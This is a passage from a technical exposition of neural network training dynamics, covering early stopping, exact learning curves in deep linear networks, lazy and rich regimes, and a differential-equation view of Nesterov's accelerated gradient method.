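plus a constant, where $R$ bounds the length of the inputs. During training from zero the first term falls and the second grows. The flow's formula gives both at every time, so a numerical solver can find the first minimum, or a slightly earlier time, without any training. The rule requires neither the noise level nor assumptions about the shape of the input distribution.

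To test the stopping rule on handwritten digits, Hoang and colleagues trained a small network, froze its hidden layers, reset the output weights to zero and retrained only those. This amounts to fitting a linear model with 10 features to 10,000 examples. For telling threes from fives, the rule stopped training after 342 updates, while test error was lowest after 356. For zeros and ones, the rule stopped after 415 updates, and the best time was 418. Early stopping helped little, since training to convergence would have raised the test error only from 0.1166 to 0.1172 in one case and from 0.0582 to 0.0590 in the other.

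The rule works less well when examples are scarce. On heavy-tailed synthetic data with 256 features, it stopped at update 45 with 16,384 examples, when the best time was update 46. With 512 examples, it stopped at update zero. It also fails when parameters outnumber examples, because the bound then starts to rise almost immediately. Overtraining is worst when the numbers of parameters and examples are about equal, so the rule is most accurate when examples are plentiful and early stopping matters least.

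## Step-shaped learning curves in deep linear networks

Kernel gradient flow reduces each mode's training error exponentially, so the training loss always falls fastest at the start. Neural networks often behave differently, and their loss can stay nearly flat for a long time and then drop suddenly, sometimes more than once. A deep linear network is the simplest model with such curves, and its gradient flow still has an exact solution.

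In a deep linear network, each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. With two layers, the prediction for an input $x$ is $W_2W_1x$. This is linear in $x$, so the network can represent only functions that a single matrix could. But the prediction contains products of weights, so the squared loss is a fourth-degree polynomial in the weights, and gradient flow becomes a nonlinear differential equation. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solves this equation for a special class of initial weights.

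### One equation per mode

Take half the squared error, summed over the training examples, as the loss. The first assumption is that the inputs are whitened, which means that $\sum xx^\top$ is the identity matrix. The data then enter the flow only through the input–output correlation $C=\sum yx^\top$:

$$\frac{dW_1}{dt}=W_2^\top(C-W_2W_1),\qquad \frac{dW_2}{dt}=(C-W_2W_1)W_1^\top.$$

The singular value decomposition of $C$ is a sum of terms $s_i\,q_ir_i^\top$, where the input directions $r_i$ are perpendicular to each other, and so are the output directions $q_i$. In this section, a mode is a pair $(r_i, q_i)$, and $s$ is the strength of the correlation between the two directions rather than an eigenvalue of the input covariance.

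The second assumption is that the initial weights are aligned with the modes. Each mode has its own direction in the hidden layer, which $W_1$ connects to $r_i$ with weight $a$ and $W_2$ connects to $q_i$ with weight $b$. The modes then never interact, and each follows gradient flow on the loss $\frac12(s-ab)^2$:

$$\frac{da}{dt}=b(s-ab),\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=a(s-ab).$$

Let $u=ab$ be the learned strength of the mode. By the product rule, $du/dt=(a^2+b^2)(s-u)$. The third assumption is that the initial weights are small and about equal in the two layers. Setting $a=b$ gives

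$$\frac{du}{dt}=2u(s-u).$$

Saxe and colleagues measure time in updates instead of flow time, so their equation is $\tau\,du/dt=2u(s-u)$ with $\tau=1/\eta$. They write the loss without the factor $\frac12$, but their update rule leaves out the resulting factor of 2, so the constants agree with those here.

### The S-shaped curve

This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population that grows exponentially until it nears a limit. Starting from $u_0$, its solution is

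$$u(t)=\frac{s\,e^{2st}}{e^{2st}-1+s/u_0},$$

and the mode reaches half its final strength at

$$t_{1/2}=\frac{1}{2s}\ln\frac{s-u_0}{u_0}.$$

For $u_0=0.001$, this is 3.45 for a mode with $s=1$ and 1.90 for one with $s=2$, or $3.45\tau$ and $1.90\tau$ updates. The table shows how much of each mode the network has learned, compared with a single-layer linear model trained on the same data.

| Flow time | Two layers, $s=2$ | Two layers, $s=1$ | One layer, either mode |
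|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.7% | 63% |
| 2 | 60% | 5.2% | 86% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 29% | 95% |
| 4 | 100% | 75% | 98% |
| 5 | 100% | 96% | 99.3% |

The single-layer model learns both modes at the same rate because whitening makes every eigenvalue of the input covariance equal to 1. The difference in speed between the modes therefore comes entirely from the second layer. Each layer's gradient is proportional to the other layer's weight, so learning is slow while both weights are small and speeds up as they grow.

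During the plateau, the network is near the saddle point at $a=b=0$, where the gradient is zero and the loss curves downwards along $a=b$ and upwards along $a=-b$. Near this point $u$ grows as $e^{2st}$, so the length of the plateau depends on the logarithm of $u_0$. The rise from 10% to 90% of the final strength takes about $2.2/s$ regardless of $u_0$. At $s=1$, reducing $u_0$ from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-6}$ doubles the half-learning time from 3.45 to 6.9 but doesn't change the rise time, so the curve looks more like a step.

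With several modes of different strength, the loss falls in a series of steps. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) describes the limit of vanishing initial weights, in which mode $i$ switches on at time $1/(2s_i)$, measured in units of the logarithmic wait. Between two switches the network's matrix contains only the strongest modes of $C$, each at full strength, and this is again a saddle point of the loss.

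The steps make early stopping more selective. In shallow gradient flow, the fitted fraction is $1-e^{-ts}$, so doubling the eigenvalue $s$ at most doubles it. By contrast, in the table, doubling $s$ raises the fraction learned at time 2 from 5% to 60%. So if noise mainly creates weak modes, a two-layer network stopped at the right moment has learned almost none of the noise.

Discrete descent follows the S-curve closely at moderate step sizes. With $s=1$, $u_0=0.001$ and $\eta=0.1$, the flow predicts that the mode is half learned after 34.5 updates. Descent takes about 36, because each update on the plateau multiplies $u$ by $1.1^2=1.21$ instead of the flow's $e^{0.2}=1.221$. Unlike in least squares, the stability limit changes during training. The sharpness of $\frac12(s-ab)^2$ is $s$ at the origin, falls to $s/2$ when the mode is half learned, and rises to $2s$ at the solution. Descent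 can therefore settle at this solution only if $\eta<1/s$, even though larger steps are safe earlier.

Random initial weights are not aligned with the modes, so the modes compete for hidden units. In simulations by Saxe and colleagues, linear networks with small random weights still followed the formula approximately, with some delay. The inputs also need not be whitened. If they have variance $d$ along $r_i$, and the $r_i$ are also their principal directions, the equation becomes $du/dt=2u(s-du)$. The final strength becomes $s/d$, but the growth rate on the plateau still depends only on the correlation $s$.

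### A conserved quantity, and lazy learning

The two weight equations imply that $a^2$ and $b^2$ grow at the same rate, $2ab(s-ab)$, so the imbalance

$$\lambda=b^2-a^2$$

stays constant throughout training. The reason is a symmetry: multiplying $a$ by a number and dividing $b$ by the same number leaves the loss unchanged. For whole layers, the corresponding conserved quantity is the matrix $W_2^\top W_2-W_1W_1^\top$.

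Conservation is exact only for the flow. Substituting one discrete update into $b^2-a^2$ gives

$$\lambda(k+1)=\lambda(k)\,\bigl[1-\eta^2(s-u(k))^2\bigr].$$

At any step size below $1/s$, gradient descent slowly reduces the imbalance between the layers while $u$ rises towards $s$. If $\lambda$ is small, $s=1$ and $u_0=0.001$, the imbalance shrinks over training by about a quarter at $\eta=0.1$ and by about 3% at $\eta=0.01$. Layers that start exactly balanced stay balanced at any step size.

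The imbalance determines the shape of the learning curve. Since $(a^2+b^2)^2=\lambda^2+4u^2$, the equation without the assumption $a=b$ is

$$\frac{du}{dt}=\sqrt{\lambda^2+4u^2}\,(s-u).$$

For $\lambda=0$ the equation gives the S-curve. If $|\lambda|$ is much larger than $2s$, the square root hardly changes, and $u$ approaches $s$ exponentially at the rate $|\lambda|$, which doesn't depend on the strength of the mode. For example, if one layer starts at zero and the other at $\sqrt{10}$, then $|\lambda|=10$, and modes with $s=1$ and $s=2$ are both half learned at time 0.069. In the mode with $s=1$, the large weight grows by only 0.5% during training, so the network behaves almost like a linear model with one trainable layer.

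Theorists call this the lazy regime, in which the tangent kernel hardly changes, as in the infinitely wide networks of the previous section. In the rich, or feature-learning, regime, the kernel adapts to the data and the learning curves are S-shaped. Small initial weights usually lead to rich learning, but a large enough difference between the layers can make learning lazy even when the network's initial output is zero, as in the example.

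Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solved the two-layer flow exactly across this whole range. They dropped the assumption that the initial weights are aligned with the singular vectors of $C$ and assumed instead that $W_2^\top W_2-W_1W_1^\top=\lambda I$. With whitened inputs, the matrix of all products of weights within and between the two layers obeys a matrix Riccati equation, a matrix version of the logistic equation with a known solution. The solution's exponential rates involve $\sqrt{s^2+\lambda^2/4}$, which is close to $s$ when the layers are balanced and close to $|\lambda|/2$ for every mode when the imbalance is large.

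The solution also gives the tangent kernel at every moment, so it shows how far the features have moved as well as how far the error has fallen. Dominé and colleagues partly justify the assumption about $\lambda$ by proving that a standard random initialisation approaches it as the network becomes infinitely wide. Their theorem requires the hidden layer to have exactly as many units as the smaller of the input and output dimensions.

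### Regimes of large random networks

Yarotsky and colleagues drop the balance assumption and start from independent normal weights with variance $\sigma^2$, but they restrict the target. In the simplest case, a two-layer linear network with $H$ hidden units has to learn the $p\times p$ identity matrix. They expand the average loss as a power series in time. Each further time derivative joins two polynomials in the weights, and they track the resulting sums with graphs similar to Feynman diagrams. When $p$ and $H$ are large, only a few types of graph matter, and which ones depends on how $p$, $H$ and $\sigma$ grow relative to each other. The table lists the main regimes for a network with two separate weight matrices.

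| Hidden units | Initial weights | Training |
|---|---|---|
| $H$ comparable to $p$ | $p\sigma^2\to\infty$ | "Free evolution": the network shrinks its own output and the target hardly matters |
| $H$ much larger than $p$ | $H\sigma^2\to\infty$, $pH\sigma^4$ bounded | Lazy |
| $H$ much larger than $p$ | $H\sigma^2$ of order 1 | Rich (the mean-field limit) |
| $H$ comparable to $p$ | $H\sigma^2\to0$ | Rich |
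| $H$ much smaller than $p$ | $p\sigma^2$ of order 1 | Rich |

The role of $H\sigma^2$ follows from the equation $du/dt=(a^2+b^2)(s-u)$. With many hidden units, $a$ and $b$ are vectors with $H$ entries and squared lengths of about $H\sigma^2$, and $u$ is their inner product. Two random vectors of this kind are nearly perpendicular, so $u$ can start near zero while $|a|^2+|b|^2$ is already large. If that sum is much larger than the target strength of 1, it hardly changes during training and learning is lazy.

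If the two layers share their weights, then $a=b$ and $|a|^2+|b|^2=2u$, so this sum can't be large while $u$ is small. Yarotsky and colleagues therefore find no lazy regime in the shared-weight model. They prove that the network has learned nothing if its kernel is the same at the end of training as at the start.

For shared weights they also obtain the whole loss curve at any ratio $H/p$. The network's matrix is $UU^\top$, and for an identity target each of its eigenvalues $m$ follows its own logistic equation, $dm/dt=4m(1-m)$. So

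$$L(t)=\frac12\sum_i\bigl(1-m_i(t)\bigr)^2,\qquad m_i(t)=\frac{m_i(0)}{m_i(0)+(1-m_i(0))\,e^{-4t}}.$$

With random initial weights, the $m_i(0)$ follow a rescaled Marchenko–Pastur law, and averaging over that law gives the same formula as summing the diagrams. With fewer hidden units than dimensions ($H<p$), $p-H$ of the eigenvalues start at zero and stay there, which leaves a final loss of $(p-H)/2$. With $H=p$, some eigenvalues start arbitrarily close to zero and have very long plateaus, so the loss eventually falls only as $e^{-2t}$, compared with $e^{-8t}$ when $H=2p$. Experiments with $p=512$ and $H=256$, $512$ or $1{,}024$ agreed closely with the predicted curves.

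The diagrams are more useful where no such shortcut exists, such as when products of three or more weights approximate a tensor (an array with three or more indices). For three-index tensors in free evolution, the loss falls as $t^{-3/2}$ if the model has few components and exponentially if it has very many. Yarotsky and colleagues have not yet proved in general that the summed series equals the loss. For one four-index model, their explicit solution covers only gradient ascent, in which the loss increases.

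### More layers, and how to initialise them

With $D$ weight matrices, aligned and equally strong at the start, the learned strength is a product of $D$ equal weights, and its equation becomes

$$\frac{du}{dt}=D\,u^{2-2/D}(s-u).$$

$D=1$ gives the exponential curve of the single-layer model, and $D=2$ gives the S-curve. For $D\ge3$ the growth near zero is slower than exponential, because each weight's gradient contains the product of at least two other small weights. If every weight starts at $\varepsilon$, the plateau lasts about

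$$\frac{\varepsilon^{-(D-2)}}{(D-2)\,s}.$$

With $u_0=0.001$ and $s=1$, half-learning takes 3.45 units of flow time at $D=2$, 9.1 at $D=3$ and 15.5 at $D=4$.

The extreme slowness that this suggests for very deep networks depends on what stays fixed as depth increases. Saxe and colleagues fix the initial product $u_0$, so the individual weights approach 1 as layers are added. The flow time then eventually falls in proportion to $1/D$. Stability requires the step size to shrink by the same factor, so the number of updates approaches a finite limit. They confirmed this on handwritten digits with networks of 3 to 100 layers of neurons, choosing the best of twenty step sizes for each depth. The best step size fell roughly as $1/D$, and the learning time levelled off.

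A finite delay can still be very long. For $s=1$ and $u_0=0.001$, the infinitely deep network learns about 145 times more slowly than the two-layer one according to their formulas, and the extra delay is proportional to $1/u_0$. In practice, a deep network therefore needs an initial end-to-end strength near 1 in every mode.

Unsupervised pretraining, which was common at the time, can provide this. It trains each layer to reconstruct its own input, which brings the strengths close to 1 along the principal directions of the inputs. This start is aligned with the task only if those directions match the input directions $r_i$ of the correlation matrix, which can be checked on a data set. The handwritten digits satisfied this condition approximately, and a pretrained five-layer linear network learned faster than one started from small random weights, even counting the pretraining time.

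Random orthogonal matrices worked as well and needed no pretraining. A product of orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so all its singular values are 1 at any depth. Independent Gaussian weights with variance $1/N$, where $N$ is the layer width, preserve a vector's length on average. But in a product of many such matrices, most singular values are close to zero and a few are very large, so most modes start on a long plateau. In the experiments, learning time grew with depth for Gaussian weights and stayed constant for orthogonal ones, although the difference was modest at the depths of around six layers then in use.

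The argument about initialisation partly carries over to nonlinear networks. Saxe and colleagues computed the singular values of the input-output Jacobian, which describes how small changes in the input spread through a network, for untrained networks with 100 layers, orthogonal weights and a saturating activation. A substantial share of the singular values stayed moderate when the weights were scaled by a factor near 1, but the singular values became extremely small with smaller factors.

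### What survives a nonlinearity

Saxe and colleagues also compared the S-curves with the training of a network whose hidden units apply tanh, which is nearly linear around zero and levels off at ±1. They trained it on 32 items, each with 1,000 features generated from a branching tree, so that the strongest modes correspond to the broadest distinctions between items. The tanh network learned the modes in the predicted order and at roughly the predicted times. Saxe and colleagues expected this agreement to depend on the task, and to fail once the weights had grown enough to push the hidden units out of tanh's nearly linear range.

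The length of the first plateau is the prediction with the best support in deep nonlinear networks. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, studied smooth activations with a single output and let only the first $r$ layers start at a small scale $\varepsilon$. The plateau then lasts for a time of order

$$\frac1\Gamma\ \ (r=1),\qquad \frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\Gamma}\ \ (r=2),\qquad \frac{\varepsilon^{-(r-2)}}{\Gamma}\ \ (r\ge3),$$

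where $\Gamma$ is the length of the average of $yx$ over the data. These are the scaling laws of the linear network, with the number of small layers in place of the total depth. The theory leaves a constant factor undetermined. After fitting it at one setting, Rawal and DeWeese predicted the remaining escape times closely on handwritten digits and small photographs, and the predictions also held for discrete and stochastic gradient descent.

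The proof needs a substitute for the conserved imbalance, which is the difference between the squared sizes of adjacent layers. ReLU units, which output the larger of their input and zero, conserve it exactly, as linear units do. For other activations $\phi$, the imbalance drifts at a rate governed by $z\phi'(z)-\phi(z)$, where $z$ is a unit's input. For tanh, this expression is about $-\frac23z^3$ when $z$ is small. At $z=0.1$ its magnitude is less than 1% of $z$, so the layers stay nearly balanced until the network leaves the plateau.

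The theory covers only this first escape, and it requires some linear correlation between inputs and outputs. It makes no prediction if $\Gamma=0$, as when the target depends only on the squares of symmetrically distributed inputs. Otherwise, it predicts that all the components of the target that correlate with the input begin to grow together, in fixed proportions. This is consistent with stage-by-stage learning. A linear network with one output would do the same, because its correlation matrix is a single vector and has only one mode.

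Deep ReLU networks also keep some of the low-rank structure seen in linear networks. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that along the best direction out of the saddle at the origin, the largest singular value of layer $\ell$ is at least $\ell^{1/4}$ times any other. This guarantee is weak at ordinary depths, since the factor is only 2 at layer 16. In a linear network with distinct modes, the other singular values would become negligible relative to the largest as the initial weights shrink.

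The order in which networks learn depends more on the architecture. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, showed that any solution of a narrow network is also a stationary point of a wider one, for instance with the extra units set to zero. Training a wide network can therefore pause near the best one-unit solution, then near a two-unit solution, and so on. In their simulations, ReLU networks added kinks to their output one at a time, convolutional networks added filters, and simplified attention models added attention heads.

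In linear networks the stages come from the data, because stronger modes grow faster, whereas in the attention models they come mainly from the random initial weights. The equation $dv/dt=v^2$, whose solution is $v(t)=1/(1/v(0)-t)$, behaves like the attention models. If two units start at 0.010 and 0.009, the second is only at 0.083 when the first reaches 1. Zhang and colleagues derived two differences from this and confirmed them in simulations. Making all the modes equally strong removes every plateau except the first in a linear network, but only shortens the plateaus in the attention model. Adding units shortens the attention model's plateaus, because the largest initial values then lie closer together, but has almost no effect on a linear network.

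For tanh networks, they expect the sequence of stages to break down in general. Small initial weights make the hidden units line up along one direction, as in a linear network. But tanh units with proportional weights stop acting as a single unit once they leave the linear range, so nothing keeps the network close to the one-unit solution. The tree-structured data of 2013 were probably a favourable case.

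Zhang and colleagues analyse the dynamics only for two-layer networks with linear or quadratic units, partly by heuristic arguments, and their results for ReLU and deeper networks rest on simulations. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists a proof covering all of training as an open problem, especially for deeper networks. Even for linear networks, the description by modes can be incomplete. *The Accuracy Well* (2026) identifies an earlier stage in deep linear classifiers started near zero, in which the predictions organise around the targets before the strongest modes dominate. A classifier's decision depends only on which output is largest, so its accuracy can change while all the outputs, and the loss, are still close to their initial values.

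## Nesterov's accelerated method as a second-order equation

In all the equations so far, the velocity depends only on the gradient at the current point. Gradient descent is therefore slow along weak modes, where the gradient is small but keeps pointing the same way. Momentum methods add part of the previous step to the current one, so speed builds up in these directions. In continuous time, they lead to a second-order equation, like that of a ball rolling downhill with friction.

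### Heavy ball and Nesterov's method

Boris Polyak's heavy-ball method (1964) adds a multiple $\beta$ of the last step to the gradient step:

$$w(k+1)=w(k)+\beta\,\bigl(w(k)-w(k-1)\bigr)-\eta\nabla L(w(k)).$$

Yurii Nesterov's method (1983) first moves ahead to an extrapolated point $v(k)$ and computes the gradient there:

$$v(k)=w(k)+\frac{k-1}{k+2}\bigl(w(k)-w(k-1)\bigr),\qquad w(k+1)=v(k)-\eta\nabla L(v(k)),$$

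starting from $v(0)=w(0)$. Its momentum coefficient is not fixed but rises towards 1. Both methods need one gradient per update, the same as gradient descent.

Suppose that the loss is convex with curvature at most $C$. Let $L^*$ be its minimum value, $\hat w$ a point where it reaches the minimum, and $D$ the distance from $w(0)$ to $\hat w$. With $\eta\le1/C$, Nesterov proved that

$$L(w(k))-L^*\le\frac{2D^2}{\eta(k+1)^2},$$

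while the corresponding bound for gradient descent is $D^2/(2\eta k)$. To guarantee a gap of one millionth of $CD^2$ at $\eta=1/C$, gradient descent needs 500,000 updates and Nesterov's method 1,414. No method that uses only gradients can improve on the $1/k^2$ rate in the worst case. Nesterov's proof was correct but gave little idea of why the method works, which is why people later looked for a differential equation.

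### The limit depends on how momentum scales

Start with heavy ball at a fixed $\beta$, and let $\eta$ go to zero with $t=k\eta$. Each step is $\beta$ times the previous one minus $\eta\nabla L$. When $\eta$ is tiny, the gradient barely changes over many updates, so the steps settle at the value that reproduces itself, $-\eta\nabla L/(1-\beta)$. The limit is

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\frac{1}{1-\beta}\nabla L(w),$$

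which is gradient flow at a higher speed, ten times higher for $\beta=0.9$. Kovachki and Stuart (2019), in *Continuous Time Analysis of Momentum Methods*, proved this and pointed out that the limit can't distinguish momentum from plain gradient descent. Anyone could get the same flow by using a larger step size.

To keep the inertia, $\beta$ has to approach 1 as $\eta$ shrinks. Put $\beta=1-a\sqrt\eta$ and let each update take $\sqrt\eta$ units of time instead of $\eta$. Subtracting $w(k)-w(k-1)$ from both sides of the heavy-ball update and dividing by $\eta$ gives

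$$\frac{w(k+1)-2w(k)+w(k-1)}{\eta}=-a\,\frac{w(k)-w(k-1)}{\sqrt\eta}-\nabla L(w(k)).$$

The left-hand side tends to the second derivative, so the limit is $w''+aw'+\nabla L(w)=0$, where primes denote time derivatives. This is Newton's law for a ball of mass 1 with friction $a$.

A time scale used in *Leveraging Continuous Time to Understand Momentum When Training Diagonal Linear Networks* (2024) covers both cases. If each update takes $\eta/(1-\beta)$ units of time, heavy ball is a discretisation of

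$$\lambda w''+w'+\nabla L(w)=0,\qquad \lambda=\frac{\eta}{(1-\beta)^2}.$$

As $\eta\to0$, the mass $\lambda$ goes to zero if $\beta$ is fixed, but stays at $1/a^2$ if $\beta=1-a\sqrt\eta$. For a real run, one can compute $\lambda$ directly, and a mode with curvature $s$ oscillates if $\lambda s>\tfrac14$. At $\beta=0.9$ and $s=1$, a step size of 0.01 gives $\lambda s=1$, so inertia matters. A step size of 0.0001 gives $\lambda s=0.01$, and the run practically follows gradient flow.

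### The equation of Su, Boyd and Candès

Nesterov's coefficient is $(k-1)/(k+2)=1-3/(k+2)$. At a fixed time $t=k\sqrt\eta$ this is about $1-3\sqrt\eta/t$, so it approaches 1 at exactly the rate that preserves inertia, with friction $a=3/t$. Su, Boyd and Candès (2015), in *A Differential Equation for Modeling Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method*, derived the limit by Taylor expansion. Divide the update by $\sqrt\eta$:

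$$\frac{w(k+1)-w(k)}{\sqrt\eta}=\frac{k-1}{k+2}\cdot\frac{w(k)-w(k-1)}{\sqrt\eta}-\sqrt\eta\,\nabla L(v(k)).$$

If $w(k)$ lies on a smooth curve $w(t)$, the fraction on the left is $w'+\tfrac12\sqrt\eta\,w''$ and the one on the right is $w'-\tfrac12\sqrt\eta\,w''$, up to smaller terms. The point $v(k)$ is so close to $w(k)$ that replacing one by the other changes only smaller terms too. Hence

$$w'+\tfrac12\sqrt\eta\,w''=\Bigl(1-\frac{3\sqrt\eta}{t}\Bigr)\Bigl(w'-\tfrac12\sqrt\eta\,w''\Bigr)-\sqrt\eta\,\nabla L(w).$$

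The terms without $\sqrt\eta$ cancel. Collecting those proportional to $\sqrt\eta$ gives

$$w''+\frac3t\,w'+\nabla L(w)=0,\qquad w'(0)=0.$$

The friction is infinite at $t=0$, so standard theorems don't guarantee a solution. Su and colleagues proved that exactly one solution exists, and that the largest distance between the iterates and this curve over any fixed time interval goes to zero as $\eta\to0$. Near the start, $w(t)\approx w(0)-\tfrac18t^2\nabla L(w(0))$, so the method moves slowly at first. As the friction decreases, the curve starts to overshoot.

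On a quadratic loss the modes separate as before. In a mode with eigenvalue $s$, the error at time $t$ is the initial error multiplied by

$$\frac{2J_1(t\sqrt s)}{t\sqrt s},$$

where $J_1$ is a Bessel function, which looks like a slowly decaying wave. (This factor also determines the statistical risk of early stopping with momentum, the subject of the next section.) What matters here is its argument. In terms of updates, $t\sqrt s$ is $k\sqrt{\eta s}$, whereas gradient descent depends on $k\eta s$. For a weak mode with $\eta s=0.01$, the natural time scale is 10 updates instead of 100. The table shows how much of the initial error in that mode remains.

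| Updates | Gradient descent | Nesterov's method | Second-order equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 82% | 88% |
| 20 | 82% | 50% | 58% |
| 30 | 74% | 18% | 23% |
| 38 | 68% | −0.4% | 0.7% |

The equation lags the algorithm by a couple of updates early on but predicts well when the error first reaches zero.

### The energy proof

For a general convex loss there is no formula for the path, but a short argument still gives the rate. Su and colleagues define an energy

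$$E(t)=t^2\bigl(L(w)-L^*\bigr)+2\,\Bigl\|w+\frac t2w'-\hat w\Bigr\|^2$$

and show that it never increases. Its derivative is

$$E'=2t(L-L^*)+t^2\,\nabla L\cdot w'+4\Bigl(w+\frac t2w'-\hat w\Bigr)\cdot\Bigl(\frac32w'+\frac t2w''\Bigr).$$

By the differential equation, the last bracket equals $-\tfrac t2\nabla L$. The two terms containing $\nabla L\cdot w'$ then cancel and leave

$$E'=2t\,\bigl[L(w)-L^*-\nabla L(w)\cdot(w-\hat w)\bigr]\le0.$$

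The inequality is just convexity: the tangent at $w$ lies below the loss at $\hat w$. At time zero the energy is $2D^2$, and it is always at least $t^2(L-L^*)$, so

$$L(w(t))-L^*\le\frac{2D^2}{t^2}.$$

Substituting $t=k\sqrt\eta$ into the continuous-time bound gives Nesterov's bound almost exactly. The constant 2 in the continuous-time bound can't be lowered, because a loss equal to $w$ for $w\ge0$ attains it. The path is then $w(0)-t^2/8$ until it reaches zero, and $t^2$ times the loss peaks at exactly $2w(0)^2$.

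The same method works for gradient flow with the energy $t(L-L^*)+\tfrac12\|w-\hat w\|^2$ and gives the bound $D^2/(2t)$. In terms of the number of updates $k$, the bounds are $D^2/(2\eta k)$ for gradient flow and $2D^2/(\eta k^2)$ for the accelerated equation. They are equal at $k=4$, and after that the accelerated bound is smaller by a factor of $k/4$.

### Why the constant is 3

The 3 comes from the difference between $k+2$ and $k-1$, which looks like an accident of how Nesterov wrote the method. To find out, Su and colleagues replaced it by a general constant $r$, so that the friction is $r/t$ and the momentum coefficient is $(k-1)/(k+r-1)$. For $r\ge3$ the energy argument still works and gives

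$$L(w(t))-L^*\le\frac{(r-1)^2D^2}{2t^2},$$

which is smallest at $r=3$. Below 3 the $1/t^2$ guarantee fails. On a parabola the loss falls only as $t^{-r}$, which rules out $r<2$, and for $r$ between 2 and 3 the loss $|w|$ serves as a counterexample. So 3 is the least friction that guarantees the rate.

More friction than necessary can still help. In six test problems, among them logistic regression and least squares with non-negative coefficients, a small $r$ was slightly faster at first and a large $r$ was better near the minimum, where overshooting is the main problem. For $r>3$ the energy also falls fast enough to prove that

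$$\int_0^\infty t\,(L-L^*)\,dt\le\frac{(r-1)^2D^2}{2(r-3)}.$$

At $r=3$ the right-hand side is infinite, which turned out to be a serious obstacle to answering the separate question of whether the iterates converge.

### Restarting

Fading friction is a disadvantage if the loss is strongly convex, with curvature at least $\mu>0$ in every direction. Gradient descent then converges exponentially, while the solution of the second-order equation oscillates about the minimum and its loss on a quadratic falls only as $t^{-3}$. A constant momentum coefficient of $(\sqrt C-\sqrt\mu)/(\sqrt C+\sqrt\mu)$ restores exponential convergence and multiplies the loss gap by about $1-\sqrt{\mu/C}$ per update, but choosing it requires knowing $\mu$, which is hard to estimate.

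Restarting the method avoids having to know the strong convexity constant. O'Donoghue and Candès had proposed discarding the momentum whenever the loss increases. Su and colleagues instead restart when the speed first drops, which in the algorithm is when a step is shorter than the one before. This resets the counter in the momentum coefficient to 1, which makes the friction high again.

Under the equation, a single mode restarts at $t=2.3/\sqrt s$, when 47% of its error remains. The weak mode from the table therefore restarts every 23 updates, which leaves about 0.05% of the error after 230 updates, compared with 10% for gradient descent. The behaviour is less simple with many modes, because one overall speed determines when they all restart.

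Su and colleagues proved that the restarted equation converges exponentially on every strongly convex loss. The guaranteed rate is very slow because their bound on the time between restarts grows exponentially with $C/\mu$, but they conjecture that the true dependence is much milder. The theorem covers only the equation, and the evidence for the algorithm is experimental. In the experiments, restarting removed most of the bumps in the loss, and convergence looked exponential even on some losses that are not strongly convex.

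### Any rate by relabelling time

Su and colleagues suggest that Nesterov's method is faster than gradient descent because each update advances time by $\sqrt\eta$ rather than $\eta$, and $\sqrt\eta$ is much larger when $\eta$ is small. This explanation is incomplete because the two times belong to different equations, and nothing fixes their units relative to each other.

Relabelling time changes the convergence rate of a differential equation without changing the path its solution follows. If we relabel the time of gradient flow as $t=\tau^2/2$, the flow obeys $dw/d\tau=-\tau\nabla L(w)$, and the bound $D^2/(2t)$ becomes $D^2/\tau^2$. This is half the bound for Nesterov's equation, even though the flow has no momentum. Relabelling with a higher power, or an exponential, gives any rate one likes. Ushiyama, Sato and Matsuo (2025), in *Essential Convergence Rates of Continuous-Time Models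 for Optimization Methods*, conclude that it is meaningless to ask which differential equation is fastest.

The comparison becomes meaningful once the flow is discretised, as it must be on a computer. In the relabelled flow, the effective curvature at time $\tau$ is up to $\tau C$, so Euler's method is stable only for steps shorter than $2/(\tau C)$. Such a step advances the original time by less than $2/C$, the same limit as in the original flow, so the relabelling gains nothing.

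Nesterov's equation keeps its acceleration only with a suitable discretisation. The ordinary Euler method, applied to position and velocity together, loses it. In the mode with the highest curvature, $C$, an Euler step of length $h$ multiplies the squared amplitude of the oscillation by $1-3h/t+Ch^2$. Stability therefore requires $h\le3/(Ct)$, so the steps must shrink as training goes on. After $k$ steps, $t^2$ is at most about $6k/C$, so the bound $2D^2/t^2$ becomes $CD^2/(3k)$, which decreases only at the unaccelerated rate of $1/k$.

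Now change one detail: update the velocity first, then move with the new velocity. This is the semi-implicit Euler method, and it amounts to heavy ball with a coefficient of $1-3/k$. Su and colleagues found that the stable step is then nearly $2/\sqrt C$ at all late times. Time grows in proportion to $k$, so the $1/k^2$ rate is compatible with stability. (Stability is necessary for convergence but doesn't prove it, since the calculation treats the loss as locally quadratic.)

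Ushiyama and colleagues turn the argument into a definition, extending an idea from a 2022 letter, *Essential convergence rate of ordinary differential equations appearing in optimization*. They choose the time scale on which the largest eigenvalue of the equation's linearisation eventually has size about 1, and call the convergence rate on that scale essential. Under suitable assumptions on the numerical scheme, no discretisation can converge faster than this rate.

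Many papers use the simpler convention of fixing the coefficient of the gradient at 1, but this isn't enough. If the gradient in Nesterov's equation is evaluated at $w+bw'$ instead of $w$, the smallest squared gradient norm so far is at most $18D^2/(7bt^3)$. Increasing $b$ seems to improve this bound without limit, which known lower bounds for algorithms rule out.

### One curve at many speeds

Wibisono, Wilson and Jordan made the freedom to relabel time part of the theory in 2016. They derive accelerated methods from a variational principle, as physicists derive the motion of a particle. For Nesterov's equation in ordinary Euclidean space, the quantity to integrate over time is

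$$t^3\Bigl(\tfrac12\|w'\|^2-L(w)\Bigr),$$

kinetic minus potential energy with a growing weight. A path that makes the integral stationary satisfies $(t^3w')'=-t^3\nabla L$, and expanding the derivative gives the equation with friction $3/t$. The friction comes entirely from the weight.

Their general formula, the Bregman Lagrangian, allows other weights and other ways of measuring distance. It contains a family of equations indexed by a number $p$, which in the Euclidean case are

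$$w''+\frac{p+1}{t}\,w'+\frac{p^2}{4}\,t^{p-2}\,\nabla L(w)=0,$$

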